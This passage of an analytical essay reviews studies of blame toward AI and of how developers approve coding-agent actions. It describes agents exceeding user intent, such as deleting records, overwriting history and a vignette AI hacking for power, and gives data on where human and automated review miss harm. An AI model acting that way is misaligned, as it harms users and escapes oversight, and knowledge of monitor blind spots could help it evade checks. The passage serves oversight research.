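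Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask about responsibility. They can have people divide it between two parties or rate each party separately. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people rate a worker's responsibility for a mistake at 60 out of 100, whether she worked with a colleague or an AI system. They also rate the colleague at 60, but the AI at only 20. If they had to divide the responsibility in the same proportions, the worker would get 50% of it when she worked with the colleague and 75% when she worked with the AI, even though her separate rating is the same in both cases.

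### Excusing oneself

In three experiments reported in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, Dong and Bocian (2023) asked people to judge either themselves or somebody else in imagined scenarios where an AI system had contributed to a wrong. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans before collecting data.

In the first study, 391 Americans imagined that either they or a person called Alex owned a self-driving Tesla. The owner chose the car's "Assertive" profile, and the car kept its speed through an intersection and hit a pedestrian. Participants rated how bad the owner should feel and how much blame the owner deserved, on scales from −50 to 50. The average was −32.6 when they imagined themselves as the owner and −36.0 when the owner was Alex. Those who imagined owning the car also rated it more capable of things like sensing its surroundings (3.9 out of 7,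 compared with 3.5).

The second experiment produced larger differences. Its 587 participants imagined that they, or a person called Riley, had $10 to divide with a stranger and consulted Delphi, an AI program that gives moral verdicts. For half of them, the story ended with a selfish split of $8 and $2. These were their average judgements, where numbers closer to zero are more lenient:

| Who made the selfish choice | Delphi had called it ethical | Delphi had called it unethical |
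|---|---|---|
| Oneself | −11.6 | −18.2 |
| Riley | −20.8 | −12.9 |

People were easier on themselves than on Riley if Delphi had approved, and harder on themselves if they had ignored its objection. They also judged Riley more harshly with Delphi's approval than without it, which is odd, since we might expect an excuse that people accept for themselves to work at least a little for others.

In the third experiment, about 280 people judged a man or a woman who had made the same selfish choice. They were more lenient towards someone of their own gender when Delphi had approved the choice (−0.5 compared with −7.6), but not when the person had consulted nobody.

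Dong and Bocian conclude that people hold AI responsible for wrongs they commit themselves but not for wrongs other people commit. Their results fit that conclusion, but they never asked participants how responsible the car or Delphi was. They inferred it from how capable the car seemed and whether Delphi had approved of the choice. None of the experiments included a human adviser, so a friend who called the selfish split ethical might have been just as good an excuse.

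### Taking a larger share

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, compared an AI teammate with a human one. In their four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, but participants did not learn which of the two had made it. They divided the responsibility with a slider, where 100 put all of it on the employee and 50 was an even split. In some versions, the participant was the employee.

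| Who the employee was | The team's mistake | Employee's share with an AI | Employee's share with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself (study 1) | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Somebody else (study 2) | Falsifying clients' finances | about 65 | 51.4 |
| Somebody else (study 2) | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Oneself (study 3) | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Oneself (study 4) | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |
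| Somebody else (study 4) | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |

The employee's share of responsibility was about ten points higher on average when the partner was an AI. This held both for falsified finances and for a filing error that only made other staff work overtime.

This finding and Dong and Bocian's can both be true, because the two teams made different comparisons. The fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues includes both. People took less responsibility themselves than they gave to somebody else, as Dong and Bocian would predict, and they also took more when their partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. The gap between oneself and somebody else was 8.5 points with an AI and 9.8 points with a colleague, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to judge themselves more leniently with either partner, and an AI doesn't appear to be a better excuse than a colleague.

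Nyilasy and colleagues think the employee's share rises because people believe that an AI has little autonomy, or freedom to choose what it does. We usually blame people less for following narrow orders than for acting on their own initiative, and an AI system works within limits that other people set. Participants in the second study also divided autonomy between the two teammates, giving the employee about 70% when the partner was an AI and 53% when it was a colleague. This difference in autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the employee's responsibility rose. The AI's apparent ability to think and feel did not account for the effect, and neither did a sense that working with an AI threatened the participant's self-worth.

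The evidence for autonomy is only a correlation, though. Participants rated the responsibility and autonomy of the same two teammates on similar sliders in one sitting, so someone who had put responsibility at 70 might have put autonomy nearby just to be consistent. The studies were also not preregistered.

I think the slider itself is a bigger problem. If people think an AI can bear only a little responsibility, they have to give the rest to the employee, as in the invented example above. People also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Most left the slider near the middle when the partner was a colleague. In the second study, the answers were about twice as spread out when the partner was an AI, so some people probably gave the AI most of the responsibility. In the first study, participants gave the AI slightly more than half on average.

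A meta-analysis by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, supports the idea that people hold machines less responsible than humans. It covered 162 studies in which people dealt with either a machine or an equally capable human. Across the 12 studies that measured how much credit or blame people gave this partner, machines received less (g = −0.51), so a randomly chosen rating of a machine would be lower than one of a human about 64% of the time.

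However, this gap may be partly due to asking people to imagine the interaction. It was −0.63 in the nine studies with imagined interactions and −0.19 in the three where people actually interacted with the partner. With only three studies, the second figure is compatible with no difference or with one as large as the overall average. The imagined interactions all took place online and the real ones all in laboratories, so Zhou and colleagues could not separate the effect of imagining the interaction from the effect of the setting.

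### How responsible people feel when money is at stake

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had 399 people in Germany play a version of the dictator game for real money. The selfish option paid €12 to each decision-maker and €2 to a recipient, and the fair option paid everyone €10. Some participants decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or with a computer, and the selfish option took effect only if both chose it. The computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. Another person received the second decision-maker's money but had no say.

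Before learning the outcome, participants rated how responsible they felt for it from 0 to 100. People who shared the decision with another person felt 14 points less responsible than people who decided alone. Those who shared it with a computer felt about 2 points less responsible than those who shared it with a person, a difference that could easily be chance. In the notation from earlier, with each letter now standing for average felt responsibility, H − S is about −14 and M − H is about −2.

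The 95% confidence interval for the difference between computer and human partners runs from 9 points lower to 4 points higher, so a ten-point increase like the one in the bank scenarios is unlikely here. Guilt and the rate of selfish choices did not differ reliably either. People did feel 19 points more responsible for the other decision-maker's earnings when a computer made that person's choice, as expected, since that person had no vote.

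The separate scales probably explain some of the disagreement with Nyilasy and colleagues, because participants could rate their own responsibility without deciding how much a computer can bear. The computer was also unusually transparent because it only imitated people's past choices, unlike a coding agent that comes up with its own way to tidy a database. Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately left unpredictable machines for later research.

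There is some reason not to rely too heavily on this experiment alone. The abstract of a conference version of *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility, whereas the abstract of the journal version (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019) reported none. But Köbis and colleagues also found no clear pattern in how guilty or responsible people felt after delegating the die-roll task, so people who use a machine with real money at stake don't consistently feel more or less responsible.

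### Does delegating to a machine reduce punishment?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment that used real money to measure punishment rather than feelings of responsibility. Each of the 149 participants had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine whether another participant received a bonus. For some, the agent was another person in the room, and for others it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did.

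The person whose bonus was at stake could add up to 40 points to the delegator's pay or take up to 40 away, with ten points worth a euro. The adjustment didn't come out of that person's own pay, unlike in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. Everyone stated in advance what they would do in each situation. These were the average adjustments:

| | Participant used their own answer | Participant delegated | Gain from delegating |
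|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right, human agent available | +20.28 | +20.94 | 0.66 |
| Answer right, algorithm available | +23.78 | +27.00 | 3.22 |
| Answer wrong, human agent available | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Answer wrong, algorithm available | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |

Only the last of the four gains from delegating is statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can escape punishment for a bad outcome by delegating to a machine but not by delegating to a person.

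This is weaker evidence than it may appear. All the averages are positive, so people generally rewarded even those who had cost them the bonus, and "escaping punishment" here means receiving about 44 cents more. Feier and colleagues also tested the gains from delegating to an algorithm (4.43) and to a person (0.97) separately, and did not report whether the first is reliably larger than the second. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that difference, so it could easily be chance. Delegating to the algorithm also earned people a few extra points when its answer was right. If that effect is real, those giving the rewards may have liked the decision to use the algorithm, rather than being lenient about its mistakes.

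Participants didn't seem to expect any leniency. When they could delegate to an algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% when they could delegate to a person, but this difference isn't reliable. Those who thought they had done badly at the puzzles delegated more.

Delegating to a human agent gained people almost nothing here, although it protected principals well in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. The agents in that game had chosen to be unfair, and receivers could punish them instead of the principals. Here the agent had only got a puzzle wrong, and nobody could cut the agent's pay. The comparison suggests that delegation protects a principal mainly when someone else can be punished. A machine has no pay to lose, so on this account delegating to one should protect a principal rather poorly.

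An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, two of the same researchers, suggests the opposite. As Kirchkamp and Strobel describe it, participants could delegate a decision in a trust game to a person or to an algorithm that copied how people had played before. Only about 27% chose the algorithm. Whatever the outcome, impartial observers gave larger rewards to participants who had delegated to a person than to those who had delegated to the algorithm. The task may explain the difference. Letting an algorithm solve a visual puzzle seems reasonable, but letting it decide how to treat someone who has trusted you may seem careless or cold.

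*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (Leib, Koebis and Soraperra, 2025) is the most direct test of whether observers punish people differently for involving a machine. In this preregistered experiment, evaluators could pay to punish real decision-makers who had received advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice. The advice encouraged either selfish or generous behaviour. Evaluators punished selfish decision-makers more leniently if they had followed selfish advice and more harshly if they had ignored generous advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no difference to the punishment.

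Evaluators considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a person's, but didn't punish them more. Most of the other research consists of ratings. If people can rate someone as more responsible without being willing to spend more on punishing them, the extra responsibility in the bank scenarios may have smaller consequences for an employee than it appears to.

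Leib and colleagues also found the opposite of Dong and Bocian, whose participants judged Riley more harshly with Delphi's approval than without it. I would trust Leib and colleagues more on this point because their experiment used real decisions and real money. But an adviser isn't quite an agent. People who take advice still make the choice themselves, whereas the developer's agent came up with the deletion and carried it out.

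### Who chose the harmful means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how blame depends on what the user asked for. In their five experiments, people in the UK and the US read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, and rated everyone involved on separate scales from 0 to 100.

In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, which is plain misuse. In another, the user only asked it to make money and the AI chose to hack. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the same instructions to a person. The table gives the average blame:

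| What happened | Blame for whoever gave the instruction | Blame for whoever did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| A person told an AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| An AI told a person to hack | 57 | 87 |
| A person asked an AI for money, and it chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI asked a person for money, and the person chose to hack | 26 | 94 |

Blame for the user fell from 87 to 50 when the user had named only the goal. Vague requests encouraged cheating in the die-roll experiments, and this result suggests that they also protect people, at least partly, from others' blame. However, the user in the story had an innocent goal. Observers might be much less forgiving if they suspected the user had hoped for something like a hack.

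In another version, the AI developed a desire for power on its own and decided to hack for that reason, yet the user still received 49 points of blame. Some people evidently think that whoever sets an AI going bears some blame for what it does, even if they never asked for anything like it.

In every role, people blamed a human more than an AI for the same action. The difference was greatest for carrying out an order to hack, where the person received 87 points of blame and the AI 47. A person can refuse such an order, and Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. Nyilasy and colleagues proposed the same explanation, but they only asked about how much the AI decided for itself, while Carro and Lagnado varied it. When the AI chose the means, its blame rose from 47 to 74.

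None of the stories had a person instructing another person, so they don't provide H. Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment by Cheung and colleagues with a similar chain of two people, in which participants generally thought the one who carried out the harmful act had caused it. When an AI was in that position, participants considered the person who gave the order the main cause. This suggests that people hold a user who orders a wrong more responsible when a machine carries it out than when a person does, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

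The results look different when neither party is in charge of the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, who read about a human and a machine acting independently in driving, medicine or military operations. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

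People therefore seem willing to hold a machine to the same standard as a person when it acts on its own, but not when it follows somebody's instructions. A coding agent is somewhere in between, because it works at a developer's request, like the AI in the hacking stories, but may run for hours and make hundreds of choices the developer never sees. Even when an AI makes the choice itself, people may not judge it as they would a person. In the hacking stories, a person who chose to hack received 20 points more blame than an AI that made the same choice.

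### Adding more parties

A developer and her agent are rarely the only ones involved. In one of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado added the company that built the AI to the scenario. In the version where the AI chose the hack itself, the company had skipped the security tests that might have revealed the problem. In the version where the user ordered the hack, the company had run the tests, learned what the AI could do and released it anyway to beat its competitors.

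Participants saw the company as a main cause in both cases. Mentioning it hardly changed how they judged the AI, but it made them more lenient towards the user, especially when the AI had chosen the hack. They were more lenient even though the user in that story had now left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

Another experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, this more detailed description lowered the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though participants rated each party on a separate scale. When the user had ordered the hack, the description made no reliable difference. The product was essentially the same in both descriptions. A manager who is told that "the AI" deleted the records may therefore judge the developer who used it more harshly than a manager who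 is told about a model, a command runner and a vendor.

I am cautious about the exact sizes of these changes because Carro and Lagnado compared people from separate experiments. The participants in the later experiments were several years older on average, and the stories differed in more than one detail. But the pattern fits the research on human groups that Kirchkamp and Strobel review, in which people feel less responsible the more others are involved.

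### Tools that share the responsibility

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested whether people assign any responsibility to something they regard as a tool. It used a car assistant that only warned the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The 746 participants read a story in which the assistant was active or inactive and the car did or didn't crash, then rated the driver and the assistant on scales from −100 to 100.

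When the car crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was active than if it was inactive, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver much more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, having the assistant active raised its rating by 137 points, to about the same level as the driver's. Participants therefore gave the assistant far more credit than blame, even though they strongly agreed that it was a tool.

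A further 194 people read the crash story with all mention of AI removed. This time, readers did not hold the warning device more responsible when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary machinery. This is convincing for the device but less so for the driver, whom readers also rated 17 points less responsible when the ordinary device was active. In their main statistical model, that drop could be due to chance, but their simpler comparison suggests it may be real. Perhaps a driver who crashes despite a working warning system seems a bit less negligent, whether or not the system uses AI.

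The results here also depend on what the AI is compared with. Longin and colleagues found that people held a driver less responsible when an AI was active than when it was inactive. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held an employee more responsible when an AI was involved than when a coworker was. Both findings can be true if people assign some responsibility to an AI, but less than they would to a coworker.

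### Whether the person could have checked

People can also hold a user more responsible when an AI helped with the work, because they expect users to check what it produces. In *The Bot Made Me Do It*, Magni and Tang (2026) asked 341 business students in Singapore to imagine preparing a presentation with a spreadsheet from a colleague called Alex, who had help with the calculations from either ChatGPT or a friend. Half of the students received a correct spreadsheet, and the others one with obvious mistakes, such as misspelled months and unrealistic values.

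Students rated Alex's responsibility at 5.20 on average when ChatGPT had helped and 4.87 when a friend had, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Magni and Tang argue that because people know AI makes things up, they expect anyone who uses it to check the results, and they see someone who passes on its mistakes as careless or lazy.

They also conclude that using AI increases the penalty for bad work, but their evidence is indirect. Using AI made Alex seem more responsible, and students who thought Alex more responsible marked bad work down more heavily. The researchers did not report a direct test of whether Alex received a larger penalty for a bad spreadsheet when ChatGPT had helped than when a friend had. Like Leib and colleagues, they found good evidence of a difference in perceived responsibility and much less evidence of a difference in the consequences for the person.

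Whether people could check the work may help explain why the experiments disagree. Alex could have spotted a misspelled month in seconds. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, people who delegated their puzzles never saw the agent's answers and couldn't have corrected them. Delegating to an algorithm didn't count against them, and may even have helped a little. The bank scenarios don't make clear whether the employee could have caught the mistake. Participants may well have assumed that people are supposed to check an AI's work but don't have to check a colleague's.

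A simple study could test this by keeping the mistake the same and varying whether the user saw it, could have seen it with some effort, or could not have seen it. None of these researchers did this or included a permission prompt.

The developer with the untidy database is probably most like the user who asked an AI for money. She named a harmless goal, and the agent chose a harmful way to reach it. If it had gone ahead without asking, observers would probably blame the agent and the company that sells it more than her. But she saw the command and approved it. If the command plainly deleted several thousand customer records, her manager may treat her more like Alex, who passed on mistakes that anyone could see. If the deletion was buried in a long script, she has a better excuse, although her manager may still ask why she approved something she hadn't understood.

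## How people approve an agent's actions, and which actions should wait for them

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic suspects that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The 97% approval rate can't show how carefully users review prompts, because if harmful actions are rare, careful and careless users will approve nearly the same share. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 were for a harmful action (an invented number), a reviewer who refused only those would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never looked would approve 100%.

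In this example, real users also refuse thirty times as many prompts as there are harmful actions. They must have reasons other than harm for most refusals, such as preferring a different approach.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is hard to interpret because a plan contains many decisions. A user who objects to 3% of steps will object to something in 39% of sixteen-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if she reads each step no more closely than she reads a prompt. Users also lose little by rejecting a plan, since the agent hasn't done the work yet, and many rejections may just be requests for changes.

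*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing whether people check an agent's work by planting known errors in it and seeing who notices.

### Planting a dangerous command

Anthropic planted a dangerous command in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more other prompts. Automated review did equally well throughout.

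Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, and people with their own data at stake might well read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and the dangerous command was meant to be obvious. Even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

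The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect fatigue or differences between the testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the two figures come from different people. Those who had already answered fifty prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

Testers caught only six commands that automated review let through. Together, the two would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a human reviewer would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. Testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those that automated review missed. Six catches is a small sample, but people and software seem to struggle with some of the same commands, which makes adding a human reviewer less useful than the 13.6% rate suggests.

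### How far to trust automated review

The 89% figure comes from commands that were supposed to be easy to recognise. Anthropic had earlier tested automated review on harder cases. In its system, a fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower model reasons about whatever the fast check flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower model reduced that to 0.4%.

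However, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast check. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the system had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Vague requests encouraged cheating in the die-roll experiments, and here they make it harder to tell what the user has authorised.

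In *Shall We Approve?*, outside researchers Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six existing safeguards, including Claude Code's auto mode, on 682 deliberately risky tasks, and 15 to 21% of the tasks still ended in harm.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The safety systems may also flag different kinds of session in each mode, which would change the percentages even if the agents did equal damage.

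### What developers say they do

In the survey of 203 developers, Wu and colleagues found that people who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, 21% of developers often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% often let them access the internet or connected tools without close review.

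Approving an action unread can be sensible if the action is familiar or low-risk, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. More worryingly, knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions unread, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. A gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved most types of action unread more often than other developers did.

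For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission prompts. About 48% said they read prompts carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If Anthropic's testers are any guide, respondents were probably less careful than they reported.

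However, 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they did, the overall approval rate mixes careless answers to trivial prompts with more careful answers to serious ones. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so an agent shouldn't treat a series of approvals as standing permission.

Reading an approval prompt helps only if the prompt contains useful information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, point out that most prompts show a raw command on a single line, whereas plans and diffs (displays of what will change in a file) give the user much more information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without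 reading them. This may be because diffs encourage care or because careful developers prefer to use them.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files to see what happens when checks fail. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge. Some reports fell into both groups. For example, a short command that runs a script doesn't show what the script will do.

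These reports are useful for showing how bad the damage from agents can be, but not how often it happens, because people don't file reports when a deletion goes well. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users recovered their files, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

None of these studies tested whether developers would read a colleague's commands more closely. They show that people apply a loose standard when approving a machine agent's actions, but not whether that standard is looser than the one they apply to human agents.

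### How supervision changes with experience

In Anthropic's usage records from February 2026, experienced users approved fewer individual actions. People with fewer than fifty sessions let every action through automatically about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

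Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each step, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but most people who interrupt an agent don't seem to be trying to prevent a disaster. The most common reasons were that the agent needed correction or missing information (32%) and that it was slow or doing too much (17%). Similarly, in a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, compared with 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

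Watching also works better for slow mistakes than for fast ones. A developer who stops an agent after ten minutes on the wrong approach loses only those ten minutes, but she is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes half a second.

The records don't follow a fixed group of people, so experience may not have caused the whole change. Someone who reaches 750 sessions presumably likes the product and may have trusted it more from the beginning. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so every new user started with prompts, even if they didn't want them.

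Many users had cut down on approval prompts. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that turns off nearly all prompts and checks. Without automated review, these users' agents would often have run with no review.

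### When asking is worth it

Whether an agent should ask before an action depends on how much harm the question is likely to prevent. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, c the chance that the person catches it, and k the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is pL(1 − c), plus k. Asking is therefore worth it when

p × L × c > k

A prompt that nobody reads prevents nothing, however dangerous the action, so c matters as much as p and L. Most discussions of risky actions concentrate on p and L.

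Asking people to approve an agent's actions takes their time. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took an average of 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. A prompt may also interrupt other work, leave the agent waiting, or lead the user to refuse something harmless.

Each prompt may also make people less attentive to the next. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability falls after too many prompts. In one version of the simulation, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for fifty prompts, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer who saw every action let through 39% of the dangerous ones. When software sent the reviewer only the riskiest 72% of actions and allowed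 the rest, 22% of the dangerous ones got through.

This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan didn't test on people. The 72% figure also shouldn't guide ordinary work, because two-thirds of the actions in the simulation were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the best share of actions to ask about is surely much smaller. The simulated reviewer also catches everything at first, while Anthropic's testers initially caught about one dangerous command in six.

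### A worked example with 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions over 25 long sessions, and 10 of those actions would do harm. Some of the figures below come from the studies above, but the number of harmful actions, the losses and the value of a developer's time are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 10 | Assumed |
| Irreversible actions | 80 | 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models |
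| Harmful actions that are irreversible | 4 | 40% of cases with a known outcome in Zhong and colleagues |
| Loss from an irreversible harmful action | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Loss from a reversible harmful action | $200 | Assumed |
| Cost of a prompt | $0.20 | Eight seconds, as in Yan, at an assumed $90 an hour |
| Chance that a person catches harm when prompts are rare | 17% | Early prompts in Anthropic's test |
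| Chance that a person catches harm when prompts are constant | 5% | Later prompts in the same test |
| Chance that automated review catches harm | 83% | The 52 real cases from Anthropic |

In this example, 4 of the 80 irreversible actions are harmful. Asking the developer about an irreversible action therefore prevents an average of 0.05 × $10,000 × 0.17 = $85 of damage, for 20 cents of the developer's time. Asking would still be worth it if each harmful action caused only $24 of damage.

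About one reversible action in 1,650 is harmful (6 of 9,920). If a developer who answers prompts all day catches 5% of harmful actions, asking about a reversible action prevents an average of 0.6 cents of damage. Even a reviewer who caught every harmful action would prevent only 12 cents of damage per prompt, which is less than the prompt costs. At the 5% catch rate, the loss from a reversible mistake would have to reach about $6,600 before these prompts paid for themselves.

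The next table compares whole policies. For two rows, we also assume that a developer who sees few prompts spends a minute on each, at a cost of $1.50, and catches half of the harmful actions she sees.

| Policy | Prompts | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 | Cost of prompts plus remaining damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | $41,200 |
| Ask before every action | 10,000 | 0.5 | $41,100 |
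| Ask before irreversible actions, with a quick look | 80 | 0.7 | $34,400 |
| Ask before irreversible actions, with a minute's reading | 80 | 2.0 | $21,300 |
| Automated review only | 0 | 8.3 | $7,000 |
| Automated review, plus a minute's reading of irreversible actions | 76 | 8.6 | $3,700 |

Asking the developer before every action is barely better than no checks. It takes 22 hours of the developer's time, worth $2,000, and prevents $2,060 of damage, nearly all of it from the 80 irreversible actions. Asking only about those 80 takes 11 minutes and prevents slightly more damage in total, because the developer is more alert. Anthropic similarly argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

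Automated review does best here because it catches far more of the damage. Its 0.4% false alarm rate would block about 40 harmless actions, but their effect is treated as negligible in the table because the agent can usually find another way to proceed. A person carefully reading the irreversible actions would do better only if automated review missed more than half of the damage.

The last row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the developer catches half of the harmful actions that automated review misses, but Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the commands that automated review had missed. At that rate, a quick look would reduce the total only from $7,000 to about $6,700. Asking is still worthwhile, though. About one in 110 of the irreversible actions that remain after automated review is harmful, so even a 5% chance of catching a harmful one is worth about $4.50 per prompt.

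The calculation assumes that software can recognise irreversible actions before they run, which it can't always do from the text of a command. If it missed one of the four harmful ones, asking about the rest would prevent about $5,100 of damage instead of $6,800. That would still be much better than asking about everything.

A company could replace several of these figures with its own. It could plant test prompts to measure how often its developers catch harm, and use its records of past incidents to roughly estimate the losses.

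### Approving plans

Reviewing a plan lets a developer correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. Suppose the 10,000 actions make up 400 tasks, and the developer spends a minute on the plan for each. The reviews would cost $600, so they would pay for themselves if they prevented at least 1.5% of the expected damage. Nobody seems to have measured how much damage plan reviews actually prevent.

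The case for having people approve plans is strongest when the agent has misunderstood the request, which is the most common reason developers step in. It is weaker when the plan is fine but one of the commands is wrong. A plan to "remove duplicate customer records" sounds sensible, but the developer can't tell from it whether the agent will identify duplicates correctly or make a backup, so approving the plan isn't a good substitute for a prompt before the deletion.

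### Writing rules in advance

Users could avoid repeated prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan's experiment, run in August 2026, compared this with two other approaches. The 113 participants didn't work in software, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks they had given it required eleven of these. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

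| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Software allowed eight actions and asked about ten | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until later. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

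Later recruits all joined the rule-writing group, so assignment wasn't fully random. But the group also did worse among people who signed up earlier. It isn't clear why. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

The rules about private information had the most room for improvement. None of the tasks required the assistant to read private information, so "never" would have blocked attempts to read it without hindering any task, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. They didn't know in advance what the assistant would try, and "ask" must have seemed a safe compromise.

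The software in the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions, and people approved 46% of them anyway. If the software had blocked what it flagged, as auto mode does, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped three actions that the tasks required. Reducing the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

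The blocking rates are only a rough measure of safety, because people sometimes welcome actions they didn't request. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some were probably glad of the help. The experiment also had no real stakes, and developers may write better rules than people who don't work in software. Still, it suggests that a rule protects people mainly when it decides the outcome without asking them. A developer who never wants an agent to touch the production database should forbid it rather than rely on herself to refuse each time.

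### Making mistakes reversible

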